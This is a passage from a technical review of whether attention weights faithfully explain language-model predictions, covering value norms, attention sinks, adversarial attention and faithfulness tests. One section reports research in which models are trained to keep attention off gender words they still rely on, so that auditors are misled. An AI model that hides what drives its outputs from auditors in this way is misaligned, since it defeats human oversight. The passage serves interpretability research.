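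Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking tokens by the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\|$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the projected value, the value vector after the head's output matrix converts it to the same number of dimensions as the running vector. In the example, this gives 0.40 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.07 for A.

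They applied this norm-weighted attention to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Much of BERT's attention weight goes to commas, periods and the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, but these tokens contribute little when measured by norm-weighted attention. The Spearman correlation between the weight and the length of the projected value was −0.69 for separator tokens, so the heads that attended to them most tended to produce the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so for ordinary words the correction probably changes the ranking mainly among tokens with similar weights.

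Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the effect of words like "the" in a way that an attention map doesn't show.

### Contribution weights

Length alone ignores direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector points along the output $o_i$:

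$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}=\alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

A token's contribution is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output's, and that vector's alignment with the output. Contributions sum to 1 and can be negative. With one head and one dimension, they are the shares in the table. In their tests, the two researchers used the combined output of all heads in a layer as $o_i$, so a head with a small output counts for less.

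They compared four measures: the attention weight, the weight times the value's length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. They tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts from GSM8K (school maths problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages). For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions. They then set the projected values of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. These tests are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

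Contribution weights did best overall and raw attention did worst. Adding direction helped more than adding length. Contribution weights still led in most conditions when tokens were ranked across all layers together instead of within each layer, but their advantage was less consistent.

The test suits contribution weights because it removes terms from the same sum that they divide up. It leaves every token in the text, and each token's content still passes through the residual connection. The results are therefore good evidence about what attention layers add, but weaker evidence about leave-one-out scores. Maiorca and colleagues' comparison with gradients offers some independent support, since weights that accounted for value size did better there than plain ones.

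Removing a token whose contribution is zero can still change the output. Suppose three weighted vectors are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their sum is (2, 0), and the last two vectors are perpendicular to it, so their tokens contribute 0% each. Setting the second token's value to zero changes the output to (2, −1), which matters if a later layer depends on the second coordinate.

### How attention sinks form

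Cunningham and Muça Cirone left attention sinks out of their main test. They report that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B gets an average attention weight of 0.708 but makes an average contribution of only 0.142. They give identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

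The usual explanation is that softmax makes a position's attention weights sum to 1 even when no token matches its query well, and the first token can take the leftover weight because it is available to every later position. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes this explanation to the researchers who first identified sinks in language models.

Attention sinks emerge after the first layer. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that attention to the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, along with the length of that token's vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that these extreme activations appear abruptly in one layer.

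Timing alone doesn't prove that the long vector causes the sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which studies sinks other than the first token, provides stronger evidence. It replaced the early-layer activations of a token that would become a sink with those of an average token, and this often prevented the sink from forming.

### Do sinks do anything?

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) shows that sinks that look alike on an attention map can have two different functions.

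A "do-nothing" sink lets a head leave the running vector almost unchanged. This requires a short value vector, and they prove how short. If the sink gets at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, no value vector is longer than 1, and the output is no longer than 0.05, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.11.

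A "broadcast" sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to it. Fesser and colleagues trained a model on a small artificial task, copying information from one token to all the others, and the model learned to do this through a broadcast sink. A high weight on such a sink reflects a real contribution, but the content may have come from other tokens, so crediting the word at that position could still be wrong.

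They found both patterns in DINOv2-Giant, an image transformer. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, another group of sinks had value vectors of ordinary length but added nearly the same vector at every position. For models that take both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument that the sink carries global information that affects the model's output.

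Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the first token, the attention sink in language models, plays a more active role by cancelling some of the output that small weights on many irrelevant tokens produce together. This output can be noticeable because the projected values of tokens other than the first point in roughly similar directions. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, these values have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another and about −0.2 with the first token's projected value.

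Suppose the sink has a value of −0.1 and the other values average 1. The head's output is 0.45 when the sink gets half the attention, about zero when it gets 91%, and −0.1 when it gets all of it. The output is therefore closest to zero before the sink has taken all the attention, and the model showed this pattern. Gradually shrinking the sink's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily raised perplexity.

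That result is hard to explain if the sink is purely passive, but it doesn't prove that the sink's purpose is suppression. The sink also acts somewhat like a constant term, and later layers might do worse without it simply because they were trained with it.

### Removing a sink

Language models can depend heavily on their attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers first noticed this when they tried to save memory by storing only the most recent tokens' keys and values. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were dropped, and keeping just four of them fixed the problem.

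The appendix to *Contribution Weights* reports a removal test that includes sinks. Removing the tokens ranked highest by attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those ranked highest by contribution weight made them deteriorate gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count this against attention because it ranks tokens with no meaning as the most critical. But by the definition of comprehensiveness, a ranking does well if removing its top tokens does great damage. Leaving out sinks makes sense for finding which content led to the prediction, but not for finding which tokens the model needs to work.

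In their results, most of the measures also erred in the opposite direction on Qwen3-8B, ranking some of the model's several sinks near the bottom. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens first therefore hurt the model's performance early on.

As with token A, the effect of removing a sink depends on the method. Fesser and colleagues found that setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero barely affected the image transformers they tested. Removing attention to the sink disrupted them, because that attention then went to tokens with ordinary values. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero did affect the models.

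*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines ten models that answer questions about images. At the layer where image sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. In the models that used full attention throughout, removing these sinks returned their attention to a sink in the text and left the output nearly unchanged. Removing them did change Gemma-4's output.

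In the four full-attention models with image sinks, the edit also made the attention map more useful. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never in the region the question was about, but afterwards it was there in 16% to 72% of images. An attention ranking can therefore improve substantially with the model's behavior barely changing.

*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that masked diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, also lose little performance when researchers mask their main sinks. In image transformers, other tokens can take over as sinks. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that after researchers masked the existing sinks, other tokens developed very large activations too. A small masking score for a sink may therefore mean only that another token replaced it.

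Leaving out the first token is reasonable when ranking the words in a prompt, especially if it only marks the start of the text. It is safer not to rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If a head gives 95% of its attention to the sink, rescaling makes the other 5% count as much as the full attention of an active head. Leaving out all punctuation is riskier because, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes, punctuation can act as a local sink while also collecting information from the words before it.

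### Gates and learned sink terms

Some recent models give heads another way to do nothing. One approach includes a learned number, called a sink term, in the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token, but with no value vector. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three real tokens and 3 for the sink term, the tokens get weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the sink term gets 0.64. The ranking of the tokens within a row stays the same, but an average over heads or positions now gives less weight to the mostly idle ones.

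The learned term doesn't always remove the old sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention.

Gated attention instead multiplies a head's output by a gate that depends on the input, so the head can produce almost nothing without a sink. But its attention weights still sum to 1, so a token can have a weight of 0.9 and little effect if the gate is nearly closed. Token rankings for such a model should use the weights multiplied by the gate. Otherwise, they will overrate tokens that have little effect, as happens with sinks in older models.

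Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the do-nothing sinks they could detect in image transformers but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Adding spare "register" tokens did not remove the sinks but moved them to those tokens.

### Mixing across layers

Even with the right value vectors, a ranking from an upper layer scores positions that no longer stand for single words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) measured how much each input token contributes to each position's vector in BERT. They computed the contributions from gradients on 408 sentence pairs and scaled them to sum to 1 for each position.

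| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

If BERT attends strongly to the position of "bank" in its last layer, around nine tenths of the vector it attends to there typically depends on other tokens. Much of that comes from nearby words, which contributed most on average in every layer. An attention map may therefore highlight roughly the right part of a sentence but the wrong word.

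Yet the original token remains easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the nearest token in the same text, which was correct 93% of the time. This is compatible with the 10.7% share because a vector can contain enough information to identify a token while depending mostly on the rest of the text. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so 10.7% is also about six times an equal share of 1.7%.

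These figures come from an older model that reads in both directions, and gradients measure only small changes. Other models will have different percentages.

### Weights that cancel out

Brunner and colleagues also show that we often can't determine a head's attention weights from its output. In the opening example, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave an output of 0.37. Weights of 0.10, 0.42 and 0.48 on the same values give the same output, although the largest weight is on a different token.

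The same thing happens in real heads once the text is long enough. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries. When a text has clearly more than 64 tokens, some value vectors are combinations of others, and a researcher can shift weight among them without changing the head's output. Brunner and colleagues prove that this remains possible when the new weights must be positive and sum to 1, as long as the weights that have to shrink aren't already too close to zero.

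They propose subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out in this way, and call the rest effective attention:

$$A^{\perp}=A-\mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}A$$

$T$ contains the projected values, and $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the set of weight patterns for which the weighted sum of those values is zero. In BERT, effective attention and ordinary attention are the same for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and increasingly differ in longer texts. The peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers disappears in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens add little.

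Effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares of a total. It also corrects only for effects within one head, not for how later layers use that head's output.

### Other routes to the output

A token can also have a large effect while receiving little attention from the position that makes the prediction. In a left-to-right model, the last token of the prompt is already at that position, and the residual connection carries its content to later layers without attention. Information from other tokens can arrive through an intermediate position. Suppose a prompt names a woman and later calls her "she". If the position of "she" attends to the name in an early layer, and the last position attends to "she" in a later one, the last position's attention weights are high for "she" and low for the name, but deleting the name could still change the answer.

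The same problem affects words that modify others. After the position of "good" has attended to "not" in an early layer, it may hold the negated meaning. Strong attention to that position in a later layer is then counted as importance for "good" alone, even when the meaning comes from both words.

Rollout follows these indirect routes, but Lan and colleagues describe two problems in deep models. Information from distant tokens can weaken on the way to the output (over-squashing), and the vectors at different positions can become more alike (over-mixing). Attention to one position instead of another is then a less reliable guide to which words matter.

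### The missing sign

Attention weights have no sign, so an attention map can't show that a token makes a negative contribution. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) illustrate this in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* with a sentiment classifier applied to the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". "Popular" receives the most attention, while LIME and one of the gradient methods show that "questionable" contributes negatively.

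The sign of a contribution weight is relative to the direction of the layer's output, not to the label. If the output in the opening example lowers the probability of the predicted class, then token C, whose share is −27%, supports the prediction.

Lopardo and colleagues worked out exactly how attention relates to gradients in a classifier with one attention layer followed by a linear output layer. With a single head, the gradient for token $t$ is

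$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}w+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,w^{\top}(v_t-\bar v)\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

where $e_t$ is the token's input vector, $w$ the output layer's weights, $\bar v$ the head's output, $q$ the query that makes the prediction, $d$ the length of the query, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the brackets describes how changing the token changes its value. The second describes how changing it alters its attention weight, which matters only if its value differs from the average in a way that affects the output.

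The whole gradient for token $t$ is multiplied by $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate in simple models. A token with almost no attention has almost no gradient, because this model has no residual connection or earlier layer through which the token could affect the output.

For LIME, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* gives an approximation. With one head and no repeated words, it is

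$$\beta_t\approx\frac32\,w^{\top}\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha'_t v'_t\right)$$

Here $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the weight and value at the same position in a text consisting only of the "unknown word" symbol that LIME uses as a replacement. If the output layer maps a token's value to zero ($w^{\top}v_t=0$), the token's attention weight does not affect its score. A token with little attention can still get a large score because of the replacement symbol's weight and value, in which case the score would reflect the masking method and not the word.

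The approximation assumes a long text in which no token keeps a large share of the attention as the text grows. This excludes attention sinks, whose deletion would greatly increase the weights of the other tokens, so the formula can't be applied directly to large language models.

Lopardo and colleagues also tried a six-layer classifier, for which they have no formula. On one negative film review, the correlation between LIME scores and average attention in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. Many of the words that mattered in that review received high attention, but the attention weights couldn't show which way those words pushed the prediction. A single review is weak evidence of how often this happens.

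## If other attention weights give the same prediction, can attention explain it?

If very different attention weights would have led to the same prediction, it seems wrong to say that the model made the prediction because of the weights it used. Jain and Wallace built half of their 2019 paper on this idea. As an argument, it runs:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, then very different weights should produce a different prediction.
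2. For many texts, very different weights produce almost the same prediction.
3. So for those texts, the attention weights don't explain the prediction.

Experiments can settle premise 2. Most of the dispute is about premise 1 and what "explain" means in it.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test premise 2, Jain and Wallace ran a trained BiLSTM on a text, kept the encoder's vectors, replaced only the attention weights, and recomputed the output. In one version, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, shuffling changed the output little even though one word had a large weight.

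In the other version, they searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in text classification or 0.05 in question answering. They measured this difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to a maximum of about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different tokens. If one word had all the attention and nearly 80% of it moved to another word, the divergence would be about 0.4. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum.

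In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. With adversarial weights mostly on "was", the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the attention weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

Some algebra shows why such weights are easy to find. In a two-class model of this kind, the prediction is roughly

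$$\hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability and $s_t$ is the log-odds the model would give if position $t$ had all the attention. Any weights with the same average $s$ give the same prediction. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, so any position with a score of −4.6 could take all the attention. In a BiLSTM, that position could be "was", because its vector can hold information from the whole review. And if every position scores between −4 and −5, no weights at all can move the probability outside the range of 0.7% to 1.8%.

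For such a text, the experiment refutes the claim that the model classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste" and not to other positions. It doesn't show whether the word "waste" mattered, because the word stays in the text throughout and the encoder may have spread its influence to every vector. Testing whether the word mattered requires masking it.

Hospital records that the model labelled as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace again attributed both results to a few words that reliably indicate diabetes.

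### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the model computes its attention weights from the text, using a component trained together with its other parts, so the weights cannot be chosen freely. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and found new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that a trained model could behave this way. They concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

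Whether changing attention weights is a fair test depends on the claim. If the claim is that a particular weight caused a particular prediction, it is fair to change that weight and hold the rest fixed, even if the model would never produce the new weight itself. Attention knockout relies on the same reasoning. But if the claim is that a model's attention generally shows which words it uses, individual swaps can't refute it, and a counterexample would have to be a whole model whose attention is misleading.

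Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one. This objection is convincing when the alternative words are evidence too. If a review calls a film "dull and lifeless", the prediction may stay the same when attention moves from one word to the other, and either word is a reasonable explanation. Jain and Wallace allow for this, but think a model should then highlight all plausible explanations. The objection is less convincing when attention moves to "was", which gives a reader no reason to think the review is negative.

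Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing. The weak agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores therefore stands even if one rejects the argument from swapped weights.

### Four tests

They then ran four tests of their own on Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks. The table gives F1 scores. The "simple model" processes each word separately, so a word's vector can't hold information about other words.

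| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Its own | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model | Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model | Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model | From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model | From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
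| Adversary (an LSTM) | Its own | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an LSTM that gave every position the same attention weight. The F1 score fell clearly on diabetes records but by less than 0.01 on SST and on two news datasets. They dropped the news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of them was the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations.

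"Attention is not not Explanation" retrained the LSTM with eight random seeds to measure how much attention weights vary with the seed alone. They varied surprisingly little on the SST sentiment dataset. In the Diabetes dataset, they varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes, so finding very different adversarial weights that give the same prediction is less impressive there.

They gave a simpler model the LSTM's attention weights and trained the rest of it. On all four datasets, it did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's attention therefore tends to pick out words that are informative on their own. But part of the gain may come from context that the simpler model lacks. The LSTM reads the whole text before setting its weights, so it could, for example, give "good" a low weight after "not".

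**A trained adversary.** To meet their own objection, they trained a new LSTM to match the original's predictions while attending to different positions. For each text, it minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where the first term is the difference between the two models' predictions, the second is the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Adversaries with an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original attention had F1 scores of 0.775, 0.942, 0.823 and 0.906, about the same as the ordinary LSTM. Pushing the divergence to its maximum lowered the score to about 0.64 on diabetes records, but only to 0.885 on IMDb.

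Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is fairly easy to manipulate, but that searching for alternative weights separately for each text makes it look much easier than it is. Unlike Jain and Wallace's result, theirs meets their own standard for a reliable adversary, so in this respect it strengthens the case against attention as an explanation.

They also point out that the simple model does poorly with the adversary's weights. On IMDb, it scored 0.700 with them and 0.863 with uniform weights. But the adversary itself scored 0.905. It classified reviews as well as the ordinary LSTM while attending to positions whose words are of little use alone, so its attention map would mislead a reader, and the reader could not detect the problem from its accuracy.

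*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) helps to explain how this is possible. Wen and colleagues grouped the encoder's vectors by attention rank and measured how much each group revealed about the model's output. In BiLSTMs with the kind of attention used in these tests, the most attended vectors were usually the most informative, with an average weighted Kendall's tau of 0.92. In adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, tau was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower. The adversaries' attention was therefore still a good guide to which vectors were informative, despite being a poor one for words. These correlations describe whole datasets, so they don't show that the ranking is right for any one text.

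### Hiding a word from attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep their attention away from words that they needed. They chose a set of words $I$ and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$-\lambda\log\Bigl(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Bigr)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 0.69 if the chosen words get half the attention and 0.01 if they get 1%.

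One task was to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, and the words chosen to be avoided were those that reveal gender. Pruthi and colleagues made gender more predictive of profession by removing most female surgeons and male physicians from the data. The table compares accuracy with the chosen words removed, after ordinary training, and after training with the penalty. Percentages in brackets show the share of attention on the chosen words, averaged over heads for BERT.

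| Task and chosen words | Model | Without the words | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon (gender words) | BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (<0.01%) |
| | BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (<0.001%) |
| Gender of the subject (pronouns) | BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (<0.001%) |
| | BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (<0.001%) |
| Sentiment with an irrelevant sentence added (the review) | BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
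| | BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.6% (<0.001%) |
| Graduate admission (rank and percentile) | BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5% (4.9%) | 74.2% (<0.01%) |
| | BERT | 68.2% | 74.7% (2.6%) | 75.2% (<0.01%) |

Except for the BiLSTM for admissions, the models with the penalty must have used the chosen words to keep their accuracy. That BiLSTM did no better with the penalty than it did without the words, so it may have stopped using them.

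Three graduate students then looked at biographies with the most attended words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention and 0% when they came from manipulated attention, although the manipulated model also relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the ordinary ones 3.00. Their answers were nearly unanimous, though three people are a small sample.

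The models used the pronouns despite giving them little attention, but they did so in different ways. The BiLSTM had moved the information to neighbouring positions. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A model without an encoder can't move information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights.

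These results mean that an auditor can't rely on attention when the developer may have something to hide, but they don't show that ordinary training hides what a model relies on. Without the penalty, the BiLSTM gave half its attention to gender words, which made up only 6.5% of the text, so its attention map would have alerted an auditor. An auditor who can edit the input can also check more directly by changing the pronouns, which should still affect the output of a model that relies on them.

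### Does the task need attention?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the dispute concentrated on the wrong tasks. In a classifier that reads one text, the raw attention score of a word depends only on that word's vector, because there is no question or second text to compare it with. They say attention then works like a gate that controls how much of each vector gets through. In tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the other text, and in translation it also depends on what the model has written so far.

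The table shows results for recurrent models whose attention weights were replaced with uniform or shuffled ones. It gives accuracy or, for translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform only in use | Shuffled in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
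| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| English to German (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

On this evidence, premise 2 fails for many tasks. Wen and colleagues also tried and failed to train adversaries that produce different attention weights for sentence-pair and question-answering tasks.

The size of the drops is partly due to how the models work, though. In the SNLI model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. With uniform weights, the model can't use the second sentence at all, and its accuracy of 33.9% is about chance for three labels. This drop shows that the weights carry necessary information, but not that the prediction depended on the most attended words. In Jain and Wallace's question-answering tasks, which also had two texts, attention agreed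 only weakly with leave-one-out scores.

Attention could still help explain a prediction even if it acts as a gate. A gate that blocks a word's vector would be quite informative if the vector held only information about that word. The stronger evidence against attention as an explanation in single-text tasks is that replacing the weights changes the predictions so little.

### Different meanings of "explanation"

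The two sides often mean different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace want to know which inputs were responsible for a prediction, which is a question about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, in this sense, it is a problem if a model can produce the same prediction with very different attention. But some researchers use "explanation" to mean a plausible account of a decision, and one decision can have several. Finding different weights that give the same prediction is then no objection, and only a study with people can test the account. Attention can also offer partial transparency, since the weights show how one layer combined its vectors, and none of the experiments in this section contradicts that.

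*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can change it while keeping everything else in the network the same. That seems too strong for a model with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the encoder's vectors fixed, and overrode only the rule by which the model computes weights from those vectors.

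Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers should state what an explanation is for and who will use it. In the papers they discuss, the goal is usually to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. For that purpose, they see no reason to prefer attention to input-attribution methods such as gradients and masking. Those methods cover the whole path from the input words to the output, while attention describes one step, where each word's vector may already contain information from other words. They also find it odd to test attention by comparing it with gradients when researchers could use the gradients instead. Even for translation, where attention maps first became popular, they cite a 2019 study in which attribution methods matched words across the two languages better than attention did.

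This argument about the goal is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on swapped weights. The argument about computation is less clear. Attention saves little compared with a gradient, which needs only one backward pass through the network, but it saves a great deal compared with masking every token of a long prompt.

Bastings and Filippova also accept that a list of token scores explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. They still think attention is worth studying to learn what different heads do. It can also be useful to other users. In one study they cite, attention trained on human labels helped people finish a task faster.

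### From one layer to many

Much of the 2019 evidence comes from models with one attention layer just before the output. A transformer has many sets of attention weights, and changing those in one layer affects the vectors and weights in every later layer.

Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including classification of a single text, so the finding that attention hardly matters in single-text tasks does not hold for transformers. But shuffling many layers also disrupts how the model combines words into phrases, so performance would fall even if the attention weights ranked the words poorly by importance.

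Different attention weights can have the same effect in transformers too. Brunner and colleagues showed that a head's output doesn't determine its weights once a text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have dimensions. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proposes giving the value vectors as many dimensions as the token vectors and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In the standard BERT, this would raise the limit from 64 tokens to 768, which is still short for a modern prompt.

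In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) try to pick out one set of weights from all those that give the same head output. Their "efficient attention" is the one whose weights sum to 1 and have the smallest sum of squares. In their experiments, ordinary and adversarial weights that led to the same prediction also had the same efficient attention, up to rounding. They conclude that attention can support faithful explanations.

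They also say they have proved that efficient attention is never negative, unlike Brunner and colleagues' effective attention. A small example contradicts this. If three tokens have values of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the head's output is 1.85 and efficient attention is about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Another gap is that the efficient weights are unique for each head output but not for each prediction. Jain and Wallace's search only had to preserve the prediction, which many different head outputs can produce.

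The results also depend on the kind of attention. Wen and colleagues tested small networks and found that attention rank had an average correlation of 0.80 with how informative the vectors were for additive attention, the main kind in the 2019 dispute, but 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use. None of their models was a transformer, so the difference is only a reason to doubt that the better results would carry over to transformers.

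*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested the effect of extra attention in language models that write text by adding up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head. At the highest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B predicted no better or worse, LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to do slightly worse, and the effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive.

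The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The rise was small in absolute terms, from about 1.1% to at most 1.4% of the attention per token. They confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back but looked for effects at distances of 40 to 90, and they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds. Individual heads could also matter even if the average effect is near zero. Geva and colleagues' knockout results show that some attention weights in a transformer matter a great deal.

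A formula from *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) helps to connect these results. When an edit to a prompt changes what a model takes from it, the change has two parts:

$$\Delta z\approx\sum_v (C'_v-C_v)\,\bar v_v+\sum_v C'_v\,(\bar v'_v-\bar v_v)$$

Here $C_v$ is the attention on part $v$ of the prompt, $\bar v_v$ is its average value vector, and the primes mark quantities after the edit. The first sum comes from moving attention and the second from changes in the vectors. Jain and Wallace changed only the weights, so their experiments measure only the first sum. Masking a word usually changes both the weights and the vectors. A word can therefore have a large masking score because of the second sum, even if moving attention would have no effect.

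Some later studies change individual weights to learn what a particular head does. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) studies how models come to output either a fact they learned or a contradictory statement from the prompt. Like Ortu and colleagues, it multiplies a single entry of a head's attention matrix by a chosen factor. An earlier study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick got different results, and *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* suggests that they may have rescaled the head's attention to every position instead of one.

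## How can a ranking be tested for faithfulness?

Most tests of faithfulness remove the top-ranked tokens and measure how much the prediction changes. Masking scores come from the same kind of removal, so these tests favour masking over attention. When a masking ranking scores well, it is partly because the test repeats the calculation that produced the ranking.

Value Zeroing, one of the methods Huang and Chan (2026) compare in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, sets each token's representation to zero in turn and scores the token by the effect. Huang and Chan acknowledge that, in theory, no ranking should beat Value Zeroing on a test that removes tokens and measures the change in probability.

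Strictly, that holds only for the first token removed. In the earlier film review, single removals rank "slow" above "dull" and "lifeless", so removing the top two tokens lowers the probability by only 0.06, whereas removing "dull" and "lifeless" would lower it by 0.45. A ranking built by removal therefore starts with an advantage, but can lose it on redundant text.

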